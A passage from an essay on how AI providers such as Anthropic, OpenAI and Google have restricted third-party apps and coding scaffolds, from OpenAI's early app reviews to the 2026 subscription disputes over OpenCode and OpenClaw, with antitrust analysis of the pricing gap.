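The court also had to weigh Amazon's claims of harm, and found the evidence weak. Perplexity said that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks. Only one of the risks he described involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon. Perplexity argued that Amazon really wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon had launched its own shopping agents in 2025. Its demand that Comet identify itself was reasonable on its face, but an agent that complied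 would also have been easy to block.

The Ninth Circuit's August ruling sent the case back to the trial court without the March injunction. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon took that route on 21 September, when it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

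That same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. According to Constantin, Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. Unlike the security complaint about login details, the complaint about personalisation concerns how Amazon sells.

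Like Comet, a scaffold such as OpenCode runs on the user's computer and uses the user's own account. If other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, a model provider would struggle to hold the scaffold's makers liable for hacking merely because they supplied the tool. But the provider could still cancel the user's subscription for breach of contract and block the scaffold's requests, which is usually enough to exclude the scaffold.

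### How often antitrust law helped the developer

No American court restored an excluded developer's access under federal antitrust law in any of these disputes. The claims about Facebook's platform rules failed before trial. A judge dismissed hiQ's antitrust claims in 2020. The closures of Tweetbot and Apollo led to no antitrust ruling.

Two cases are more promising for developers. Phhhoto, an app for short looping videos, sued Meta in 2021, alleging, among other things, that Instagram had withdrawn its access to a friend-finding function. A trial court dismissed the suit as filed too late, but a federal appeals court revived it in December 2024 without deciding whether Meta had broken the law. In March 2024 the Justice Department accused Apple of monopolising smartphones, in a complaint that mentioned Apple's treatment of cross-platform messaging. A judge let that case proceed in June 2025,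 a year and a half after Beeper Mini failed.

Companies won relief faster under state law. PeopleBrowsr, an analytics company, paid Twitter more than $1 million a year for a full feed of tweets. When Twitter moved to end the arrangement in 2012, a California court ordered it to keep supplying the feed temporarily, and a settlement extended access to the end of 2013. hiQ's injunction against LinkedIn lasted much longer and rested partly on a claim that LinkedIn had interfered with hiQ's customer contracts. A developer with a contract, or with customers whose contracts depend on access, may therefore have a better chance of an early court order than one who must first prove a monopoly.

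These disputes are not a representative sample. They became well known largely because developers lost their products, and a platform that kept an API open on its lawyers' advice would have attracted no attention. Publicity also led to some changes that antitrust suits did not. Facebook dropped its rule against apps that copied its core functions two years before the FTC sued, and Reddit exempted accessibility apps within weeks.

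## AI providers review apps and cut off rivals, 2020 to August 2025

Unlike Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, which opened their interfaces first and restricted them later, OpenAI restricted its API from the start. When it launched the API in June 2020 to sell access to the language model GPT-3, it required developers to get permission before releasing an app. It dropped that requirement in October 2022. In 2025 Anthropic cut off its customers Windsurf, a coding tool, and OpenAI for reasons that had much more to do with competition than with what their software might do.

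### OpenAI's app review

OpenAI put every proposed app through what it called a production review. The company asked how open-ended and risky the app was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI hoped to catch spam, harassment, radicalisation, deliberate deception and astroturfing (faked grassroots support). It worried most about apps that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by filtering the output, limiting its length, keeping the app to one topic or having a person check the results.

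The changelog in OpenAI's usage policies records detailed requirements for case-by-case decisions from March 2021. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), OpenAI in this period generally accepted apps that extracted keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and decided case by case on apps that wrote social media posts. It did not want open-ended chatbots, but would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions.

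A developer could build that chatbot by placing a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the bot declines to discuss an election. OpenAI could monitor the prompts to see whether the app stayed as narrow as the developer had promised. The samples are part of the software around the model, so OpenAI was in effect reviewing simple scaffolds.

Some developers found the conditions too strict. Jason Rohrer ran Project December, a site where people could customise GPT-3 chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI worried that users would train racist or overtly sexual bots. It told Rohrer to restrict the project and add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, partly because he thought the conversations were private, and OpenAI began to cut off his access.

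OpenAI's safety reason is easier to believe because the company had no chatbot of its own to protect at the time. In the developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an OpenAI employee confirmed to a user that safety was the main test for approval. *Exploring GPT-3*, a programming book from Packt, says the review also helped OpenAI plan how much computing capacity new apps would need.

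In another forum thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer complained that OpenAI had changed the rules halfway through his project. He suspected that its ban on romantic chatbots protected the company from bad publicity more than it protected users.

### Why OpenAI stopped reviewing apps

By March 2021, more than 300 live applications used GPT‑3 and tens of thousands of developers were working with it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That November, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for new developers but kept reviewing apps before launch. On 25 October 2022, it let developers launch without waiting for a review decision, as long as they followed its policies. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring them to register apps.

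Developers had mixed feelings about the October change. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system. Another feared spending months on an app and discovering only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules.

OpenAI said it would now use both automated and manual monitoring to look for violations. *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* quotes the company's prediction that this would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less "up-front friction".

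OpenAI's experience up to then supports the prediction. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had not expected other problems to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's output to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on violations. A reviewer reading a developer's plan can check only for dangers that somebody has foreseen, whereas monitoring can detect what users actually do. However, nobody can count the harmful apps that developers never submitted because they expected a refusal.

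Three weeks after it ended registration, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had discouraged other developers from building. OpenAI had meanwhile trained its models to follow instructions better and developed new content filters, so the release does not prove that the earlier rule was insincere. But if OpenAI had reviewed other developers' chatbots after that, it would have been reviewing its competitors' products.

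Shevlane supports what he calls structured access, in which a developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls how people use it. He acknowledges the objection that this concentrates power in AI companies, which may have a commercial interest in deciding who gets access to what. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. No such body existed when OpenAI began to require prior approval of intermediaries in November 2026.

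### Contracts that prohibit competing products

OpenAI and most other providers kept a different restriction in their contracts, one that bars customers from using a model to compete with its maker. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects such clauses.

| Terms | What they prohibited |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
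| Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | Using the model or its output to improve any other large language model |
| Google's Gemini API, May 2024 | Using the service to develop models that compete with it |
| Anthropic's consumer terms, May 2024 | Developing any product or service that competes with Anthropic's, including AI models |
| Microsoft, July 2024 | Using its AI services to create, train or improve any other AI service |

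The clauses exist because a competitor can send a model thousands of prompts, record the answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them. Stanford researchers used this method in 2023 to train Alpaca, a small model, on answers from an OpenAI model. Meta dropped its prohibition in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, and asked instead that models derived from Llama include "Llama" in their names.

A clause of this type limits what customers may make with a model, so it differs from a scaffold rule, which limits which software may send the model requests. OpenAI's and Google's clauses do not restrict a coding tool such as OpenCode, because it does not train a model. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) expressly allowed customers to build its API into their own products.

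Anthropic's commercial terms come much closer to a scaffold rule, because they also prohibit using Claude "to build a competing product or service". Since Anthropic sells Claude Code, this clause could be read to cover every coding tool that runs on Claude. Anthropic clearly did not apply it that way, because it sold Claude to Cursor and other makers of such tools. But many good customers arguably breach the clause, so Anthropic could readily cite it to drop any one of them.

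OpenAI's current policy justifies its own clause on safety grounds, saying that training another model on OpenAI's output can pass on capabilities without the safeguards that should go with them. That could well happen, but the clause does not closely match the danger because it covers only models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's. It would stop a careful competitor from training a well-protected chatbot, but might not stop somebody from training a specialised model for a harmful purpose.

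Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of these clauses. Copyright probably does not protect a model's output, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a stranger can train on output that a customer posts online. They also think competition law might invalidate some of the prohibitions. When they wrote, no model maker had sued anyone for damages or an injunction under such terms. Some had suspended accounts, which a provider that hosts its own model can do without going to court.

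### Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, made a code editor that competed with Claude Code and let users choose among several companies' models. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude 4 and gave first-day direct access to Cursor and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, but not to Windsurf, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

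In early June Anthropic also withdrew nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly from it for three older models, versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It gave less than a week's notice, reportedly about five days. Windsurf said in its announcement, preserved as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), that it had always been willing to pay and wanted to keep recommending Claude to its users. It could buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough at such short notice.

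Windsurf removed the older Claude models from its free plan and trials, warned other users of temporary shortages, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. People with their own Anthropic API key could still use Claude in Windsurf by entering the key.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision on stage a few days later. He said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to serve customers who would work with it long term, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (TechCrunch, *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents*, 2025). The Decoder took him to mean that the reported purchase was the main reason (*Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025).

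The shortage was probably real. Kaplan said Anthropic had only just begun to use a large new cluster of Amazon's chips. But a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's capacity rather than another customer's. Anthropic also let Windsurf's users continue with their own API keys, and a request takes the same computing power with either key. The arrangement would have saved capacity only because many users would not go to the trouble or expense of using their own.

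Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that Windsurf was also still independent, as far as anyone publicly knew. OpenAI never bought the company. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and some key staff, and Cognition took over the rest of the company in July.

By 16 July, about six weeks after the cut-off began, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the ones they had lost. Free users still needed their own keys. Anthropic may have had more capacity by then, but the timing suggests that its main concern was who would own Windsurf.

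### OpenAI loses its own access

Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access to the Claude API became public on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch, in "direct violation" of Anthropic's terms. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, identifies the relevant term as the ban on building competing products, which lists training competing models as an example.

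OpenAI did not deny using Claude, but its communications chief, Hannah Wong, said that AI companies normally evaluate each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Wired reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

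Both accounts could be true. A company that compares two models on coding learns where its own is weaker, and will naturally use the result when it trains the next version. Whether that counts as "building" a competing product depends on how one interprets the clause, which Anthropic wrote. The breach would be clearer if OpenAI's engineers also used Claude Code to write software for GPT-5, but Wong's statement dealt only with evaluation. Neither company's statement mentioned evidence that OpenAI had trained a model on Claude's answers, which is the main thing these clauses are meant to prevent.

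Anthropic did not claim that OpenAI had used Claude dangerously. If anything, safety was a reason to let OpenAI keep its access, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. Anthropic seems to have accepted this in principle, since it said it would still allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse took this promise to include OpenAI, but The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

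The dispute also had little to do with third-party scaffolds, since the scaffold Anthropic complained about was its own. Anthropic objected to the customer, so OpenAI could not have solved the problem by switching software.

### The supplier's freedom and the developer's dependence

Anthropic has a good argument that it should not have to help its strongest competitor. If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, it could have seen how Claude handled many real programming tasks, and Anthropic would have had to rely on a contract to stop OpenAI from using that information. A provider that is short of capacity also has reason to favour customers who are likely to stay, because it must commit to data centres long before it knows how much demand there will be.

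Windsurf also had other options. In its announcement, it called Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong alternative and said that the value of its product had never been limited to the model. Windsurf had just lost its supplier and probably wanted to reassure its users, so it may have overstated its position. But if it had argued in court that it could not compete without Claude, it would have found that statement awkward to explain.

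*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) presents Windsurf as its main example of a dominant supplier using a "kill switch" against a competitor, as part of its case for a neutrality rule. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that nine in ten companies in the startup programme Y Combinator's summer 2025 group were built around AI, nearly all on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Few of them could afford to build their own model, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ramzanali and Wheeler do not mention that Windsurf's paying users had Claude again within six weeks, though that is a long time for a young company whose users can switch to Cursor in an afternoon. Whether Anthropic was dominant is also disputed.

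The harm also reaches developers who never lose access. After June 2025, a startup hoping to sell itself to a large AI company had to consider that it could lose an important supplier over a mere report of a sale. When Kaplan's interviewer pointed out that Cursor, a far bigger customer than Windsurf, had begun training its own models, Kaplan replied that many companies did so and that he expected to work with Cursor for a long time. So Anthropic tolerated a customer that was building models, but not one that a model maker might buy. Developers could not have worked out this distinction from Anthropic's terms, which prohibited competing products in general.

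Anthropic's freedom to choose its customers seems to outweigh OpenAI's interest in using Claude, because OpenAI had excellent models of its own and did not depend on Claude to serve its customers. Windsurf did depend on Claude, and the short notice Anthropic gave it is harder to defend than the decision to cut it off. Anthropic could have waited until OpenAI completed its purchase of Windsurf, or given Windsurf a few months to arrange other capacity, and required it to keep Claude's output away from OpenAI in the meantime. That would have tied up some scarce capacity for a little longer, but Anthropic would not have been selling Claude to OpenAI, because OpenAI did not own Windsurf.

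## Subscriptions closed to third-party scaffolds, January 2026 onwards

Anthropic had cut off Windsurf because of who might buy it. In 2026 Anthropic and Google restricted a much larger group, subscribers who used flat-rate accounts in third-party scaffolds. Anthropic's API stayed open to OpenCode and similar tools throughout, so the dispute was about whether subscribers could use an allowance they had already paid for in the scaffold they preferred.

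### OpenCode and Antigravity

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed on X that Anthropic's January block on OpenCode and other scaffolds posing as Claude Code was deliberate. VentureBeat reported that he gave technical reasons, saying that unauthorised scaffolds caused bugs and usage patterns Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users who hit an error often blamed the model. He also wrote that these scaffolds sent none of Claude Code's usual telemetry, the automatic reports on how a program is running, which made it hard for Anthropic's staff to help subscribers who asked about a usage limit or a ban.

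OpenCode's makers responded by launching OpenCode Black, a $200 monthly plan that reportedly gave access to the models through a business API account, and by arranging with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. Programmers disagreed about the block. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile". A developer known as banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at API prices for past use.

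In mid-February, Anthropic added its ban on Claude logins in other companies' products to its documentation. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex. But many toolmakers had built on the Agent SDK, Anthropic's own kit for making agents, and tools such as NanoClaw asked new users to sign in with the credentials that the documentation ruled out.

Google acted more harshly the same month. It cut off access to Antigravity, its coding tool, for subscribers who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Many got no warning, and some were paying about $250 a month. Varun Mohan, who ran Windsurf before Google hired him, wrote on X that a surge of what he called malicious usage had badly degraded the service for everyone else. He conceded that some of the users had not known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way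 to regain access. If Google could tell that these users were acting innocently, it could have blocked OpenClaw's requests and left their accounts alone, as Anthropic mostly did with OpenCode.

### OpenClaw loses subscription coverage

OpenClaw, which can run agents around the clock, became hugely popular at the start of 2026. iFeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies were running by April. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had by then joined OpenAI.

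Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw. The change took effect at noon in California the next day. In *Tell HN*, a post on the programming forum Hacker News, the user firloop shared Anthropic's email to subscribers. Anthropic wrote that third-party scaffolds put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it needed to prioritise customers using its core products. The rule would apply first to OpenClaw and later to all other third-party scaffolds.

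Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude login if they paid for "extra usage", which is billed separately from the plan. Anthropic offered them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, up to 30 percent off usage bought in advance, and a refund for anyone who wanted to leave. These terms were much better than the ones Windsurf got, but the notice was shorter, at less than a day.

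Anthropic had a plausible reason to restrict heavy users. Cherny wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). One Hacker News commenter guessed that a typical subscriber uses about 15 percent of the allowance and an OpenClaw user six to eight times as much. If that is roughly right, a flat price that covers the cost of serving a typical subscriber could lose money on nearly every OpenClaw user.

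Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic could lower its five-hour and weekly limits if people used too much. He regularly exhausted his own plan with "/loop", a Claude Code command that repeats a task on a schedule. A third suggested that Anthropic count heavy use at a higher rate if it continued day and night. That rule would restrict someone running "/loop" all night as much as someone running OpenClaw. Anthropic published no figures comparing the two groups, and without them its capacity argument supports limiting continuous use better than it supports limiting other companies' software.

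Anthropic's later decisions have also weakened the capacity argument since April. Its *Plans & pricing* advertises a $200 plan called Ultra "for your longest tasks", and by the end of November verified Ultra subscribers had no five-hour limit. Anthropic would be unlikely to sell such a plan if it still feared long agent runs on flat-rate subscriptions. It may have more computing capacity than it did in the spring, but that would also give it less reason to keep treating third-party scaffolds differently.

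#### Did Anthropic copy first and exclude later?

Steinberger said he had urged Anthropic to reconsider. He also complained that the company had copied popular features into its own closed scaffold and then locked out open-source developers. Shortly before the April change, Anthropic had released Channels, which lets people send instructions to Claude Code from Telegram or Discord, a feature OpenClaw already had.

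The order of events only partly supports him. Anthropic started blocking subscription logins in January, before Channels existed, so it did not wait for a substitute before enforcing its rule. Copying a popular feature is also normal competition, and customers usually benefit when a rival copies well.

The charge matters more as evidence about the capacity argument. By April, Anthropic was encouraging subscribers to run Claude Code on a schedule and send it instructions from their phones, for a flat price. It evidently accepted agents that worked while their users were away, as long as the agents ran in Claude Code.

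### A separate credit, announced in May and withdrawn in June

In mid-May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would cover OpenClaw again, but from a separate allowance. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called this a major reversal. From 15 June, subscribers would get a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on their plan, according to the code editor company Zed. Anthropic would charge usage against the credit at full API rates. A person who used $1,000 worth of tokens a month would exhaust even the largest credit in about six days.

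The credit also covered some of Anthropic's own software, including the Agent SDK and "claude -p", a mode of Claude Code that carries out a single instruction and exits, which is useful in automated scripts. People who ran those scripts had been using their ordinary plan limits and would no longer be able to. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* concluded that heavy automated use would cost more than before. Axios reported that replies to the announcement on X were hostile and that some subscribers said they were moving to Codex.

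The May plan was fairer than the April rule in one respect, because it separated automated from interactive use even within Anthropic's own products, which fits a concern about capacity. But Anthropic did not apply the distinction consistently. Zed explained that people using Claude Code inside its editor would also have to draw on the credit, even if they typed every request by hand. They would not have to if they typed the same requests in Anthropic's own window.

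The credit never took effect. According to iFeng, Anthropic announced on 15 June that the credit had started, then put it on hold about two hours later. Anthropic then said that use of the Agent SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits "for now".

### The rules in December 2026

That June statement and Pi's warning about per-token billing probably concern two different ways to use a Claude login. Pi uses the login to contact Anthropic's servers itself. OpenClaw can instead start the user's own copy of Claude Code and pass instructions to it. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* treats that usage as part of the subscription.

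Anthropic also closed this second route for a time. *Switching OpenClaw to CLI backends for Claude and Codex* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic demanded extra payment even when OpenClaw worked through Claude Code. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how it detected this. It may have relied on a setting that OpenClaw used to disclose that another program was managing the session. If so, users were paying more because of that disclosure. Clauday's *Anthropic Quietly Blesses OpenClaw's Claude CLI Reuse* relays OpenClaw's later report that Anthropic's staff had allowed the practice again. This assurance was informal, and Anthropic could withdraw it.

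Since November, Anthropic has also been testing "linked billing", an official way for users to let a third-party app charge its Claude usage to their own account without handing over an API key. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线，第三方应用AI消费能“按需结算”* reports that users can set a monthly spending limit, capped at $50 for apps that are themselves still in testing. Digital Matters' *Claude Linked Billing* (2026) describes linked billing as a way for developers who build apps for clients to have those clients pay for the apps' Claude usage.

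| How a third-party scaffold reaches Claude | What the user pays |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own API key | API prices |
| The user's own copy of Claude Code, signed in to a plan | Apparently nothing beyond the plan, up to its limits |
| A plan login used directly by the scaffold | API prices, according to Pi's warning |
| Linked billing | API prices, charged to the user's Claude account |

Anthropic's written rules are stricter than they appear in the table. Anthropic still bars developers from collecting or storing Claude login credentials. It lets a company host Claude Code for its customers if the program is unmodified and each customer signs in and pays separately. OpenClaw offers to save a subscription login token and use it for direct requests. Those requests carry a Claude Code version number because Anthropic checks the version before serving newer models, but the number is uncomfortably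 close to the false label that got OpenCode blocked.

In October, Anthropic also began giving Max, Ultra and Team subscribers monthly API credits. Max costs $100 a month and includes $100 in credits, Ultra costs $200 and includes $200, and Pro costs $20 and includes none. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says the credits don't cover Claude Code or linked billing, but they do cover ordinary API use, which should include a scaffold that runs on the subscriber's own key. Max and Ultra subscribers therefore got roughly what the May plan had promised them for third-party scaffolds, and kept their full allowance in Claude Code.

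### OpenAI's opposite policy

After its January agreement with OpenCode, OpenAI also let OpenClaw users draw on their ChatGPT subscriptions through Codex, while Anthropic was charging OpenClaw users extra. When Anthropic announced the May credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

There is less evidence that this policy continues. In May, Axios described OpenAI as taking the opposite approach "at least for now". OpenAI's terms for its "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature do not guarantee that a subscriber can use a full Codex allowance in any scaffold. The clearest reports of people doing so in OpenCode and OpenClaw date from the first half of the year.

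OpenAI had commercial reasons to open its subscriptions to other scaffolds. Programmers who relied most on agents preferred Claude, so OpenAI had customers to win and Anthropic had more demand than it could easily serve. A former employee of several AI labs told Axios that Anthropic cared about running its models efficiently, while people at OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more money. OpenAI's example shows that a provider can open its subscriptions without technical trouble, but not that Anthropic could have afforded to do so in April.

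It also gave dissatisfied subscribers an alternative, which weakens any claim that Anthropic had market power over them. They have that alternative only as long as at least one strong provider keeps its subscriptions open to third-party scaffolds.

### What light and heavy users would pay

The gap between subscription and API prices is the main obstacle for third-party scaffolds. The example below shows its size for two people who use Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, for a month. The light user writes code with it a few times a week on the Pro plan. The heavy user keeps agents running for much of the day on Ultra. The token counts are invented, but the prices are those that OpenClaw and Anthropic listed in November 2026.

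| | Light user | Heavy user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier text reused from the server's memory, at $0.20 per million tokens | 20 million: $4 | 2 billion: $400 |
| New text sent to the model, at $2.50 per million | 2 million: $5 | 120 million: $300 |
| Text the model writes, at $10 per million | 0.4 million: $4 | 30 million: $300 |
| Total at API prices | $13 | $1,000 |
| Price of the plan | $20 | $200 |
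| Plan price minus API total | $7 | −$800 |

If they cancelled their plans and used OpenCode with an API key, the light user would save $7 and the heavy user would pay five times as much. The example assumes that Ultra's limits allow $1,000 worth of usage. Anthropic does not disclose the amount, but the January estimate for a $200 plan was roughly that high.

The results depend on the model. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much for new text and for output, so the same tokens would cost the light user $22 and the heavy user $1,600, and even the light user would do slightly better with a subscription. Discounts for buying usage in advance help only a little. The 30 percent discount that Anthropic offered in April would reduce the heavy user's $1,000 to $700.

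#### The bundle test

American and European courts use different tests to decide when a gap like this is illegal. One American test comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Cascade Health Solutions v. PeaceHealth*. PeaceHealth and McKenzie were competing hospital companies in Lane County, Oregon. PeaceHealth provided both ordinary and highly specialised care, while McKenzie provided only ordinary care. PeaceHealth gave insurers a discount on specialised care if they also used PeaceHealth for ordinary care. McKenzie could match PeaceHealth's price for ordinary care and still lose an insurer, because it had no specialised care to discount.

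The Ninth Circuit set aside a jury verdict for McKenzie because the jury had not been required to consider whether any price was below cost. The court adopted a test that subtracts the entire discount on the package from the price of the product that the rival also sells. If the result is below what that product costs the seller to supply, an equally efficient rival could not match the offer. The discount can then break the law if the seller has monopoly power or is dangerously close to gaining it.

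For Claude, the product that rivals also sell is the scaffold. Anyone can install Claude Code and pay only for tokens, so its own price is zero. The heavy user's package would cost $1,000 if bought separately but costs $200 as a subscription, a discount of $800. Subtracting that discount from Claude Code's price leaves minus $800. This is below Anthropic's cost of supplying Claude Code to one more person, which is very small but not negative. The subscription therefore fails the test for the heavy user but passes for the light user, who gets no discount.

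Anthropic would reply that it sets one price for all Ultra subscribers, so a court should look at the average. If the average subscriber uses 15 percent of a $1,000 allowance, as the Hacker News commenter guessed, the usage is worth $150 at API prices. The package costs $50 more than its parts, so it passes the test. A scaffold maker would answer that it competes mainly for heavy users, who care most about their tools. Both positions are reasonable, and a court would need Anthropic's usage records to choose between them.

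#### The margin test

The EU's top court has considered the same gap from the rival's side. In the early 2000s, TeliaSonera owned most of Sweden's telephone lines. It sold broadband to households and sold network access to other companies that did the same. The Swedish competition authority accused it of setting the two prices too close together for those companies to survive. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the EU held that such pricing by a dominant firm can be an abuse in itself, even if the firm had no legal duty to supply its rivals.

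The usual question is whether the dominant firm could sell its own retail product without a loss if it paid the price it charges rivals. A scaffold maker that bought the heavy user's tokens for $1,000 and charged $200, the price of OpenCode Black, would lose $800 before paying its own staff. On the light user, it would have $7 left to cover the cost of its scaffold. In the Swedish case, the Court thought that a negative margin would probably drive out rivals, while a small positive margin required more evidence of harm. The dominant firm can still defend itself by showing that the arrangement benefits customers enough to outweigh the harm.

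In its 2003 decision against Deutsche Telekom, the European Commission compared the wholesale price with a weighted average of the company's retail prices. A rival that attracted typical subscribers, who each use $150 a month, would keep $50 a month from each. But a new scaffold with a flat price tends to attract the heaviest users first, particularly when Anthropic has just turned them away. An authority that relied on Anthropic's average customer could therefore overestimate a small rival's chances.

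Efficient reuse of text that the servers have already processed explains little of the gap, although Anthropic might also argue that it makes Claude Code cheaper to serve. On Sonnet 5.5, the API already charges a tenth as much for reused text as for fresh input, and a well-written third-party scaffold gets that discount too.

#### Why the margin test mostly fails in America

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar claim in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). Four small internet providers in California bought access to AT&T's lines and competed with AT&T for households. They said AT&T's wholesale price was so high and its retail price so low that they could not make a profit. The Court reasoned that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, it had no duty to set a wholesale price that left them a margin. The low retail price would be illegal only if it was below AT&T's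 own cost and AT&T was likely to recover its losses later by raising prices.

A scaffold maker could hardly meet that standard, because it would have to show that Anthropic loses money on the subscription, not just that the subscription is cheaper than the API. If serving tokens costs Anthropic a fifth of the API price or less, it does not lose money even on the heavy user. It would lose money on the average Ultra subscriber only if serving tokens cost more than the API price.

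The hospital test and the Supreme Court's rule can therefore lead to opposite results on the same $800. PeaceHealth's discount resembles the offer to an individual, who gets Claude Code and cheap tokens together. AT&T's prices are closer to those facing Cursor, which buys tokens from Anthropic and sells its own subscription. Anthropic would describe any American lawsuit as a complaint about margins. A claimant would have a better chance arguing that it is a bundled discount in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but would still need to prove monopoly power or something near it.

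#### What the API credits change

The monthly credits complicate both tests. Someone who already spends $200 a month on Claude in OpenCode can instead buy Ultra for $200, use the credits in OpenCode, and also get a large Claude Code allowance. OpenCode costs that person no more than before, but Anthropic has in effect given them its own scaffold, with tokens, for free.

The credit arrangement helps a third-party scaffold survive as a second tool and lets subscribers compare it with their main one. But it makes it harder for the scaffold to become anyone's main tool, because the heavy user still has to pay $800 once the credits run out. Pro subscribers, who are the most likely to be trying a scaffold for the first time, get no credits.

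### Which reasons metered pricing answers

Metered pricing almost completely answers the cost argument, because OpenClaw's users pay for what they consume and a wasteful scaffold costs its own users money. If the heavy user's scaffold failed to reuse a tenth of the 2 billion tokens of earlier text, the user's bill would rise by $360. Claude Code's users pay the same metered rates only after they have used up their allowance, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, while users of a scaffold such as Pi pay them from the first token.

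Metering helps less with a shortage of computing capacity. The standard API price is the same at all hours, so it discourages use in general but does little to move it away from peak hours. A provider short of chips at peak hours needs limits that apply then, and it can apply them to every scaffold. Still, Cherny said he wanted to prioritise customers using Anthropic's "products and API". That included anyone willing to pay API prices in OpenClaw, so his concern in April was evidently how much OpenClaw's users paid for the capacity they used.

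Charging by the token doesn't make faults easier to diagnose, and it doesn't supply the missing telemetry. OpenCode has the same bugs however its users pay, and those users may blame Claude for them just as readily. The telemetry's value for safety is separate from its value for customer support. Anthropic could specify the diagnostic reports it needs and open flat-rate plans to any scaffold that sends them. If it worried mainly about support costs, it could also decline to help subscribers with problems in other companies' software.

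The mistaken bans happened because Anthropic's abuse filters reacted to traffic that claimed to come from Claude Code but did not behave like it. An API key removes that confusion because the scaffold no longer has to identify itself as Claude Code. Honest identification solves the problem, not the higher price. Linked billing already lets Anthropic recognise an approved third-party app through a user's login. Anthropic could use the same mechanism to let that app draw on a subscription, with whatever limits it sets for Claude Code.

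## What control of the scaffold adds to safety, and the approval rules of 2026

A provider that excludes third-party scaffolds for safety reasons rather than cost has to argue that its model does less harm in a scaffold it controls. Whether that is true depends partly on which safeguards stop working when someone else writes the scaffold.

### Safeguards on the provider's servers

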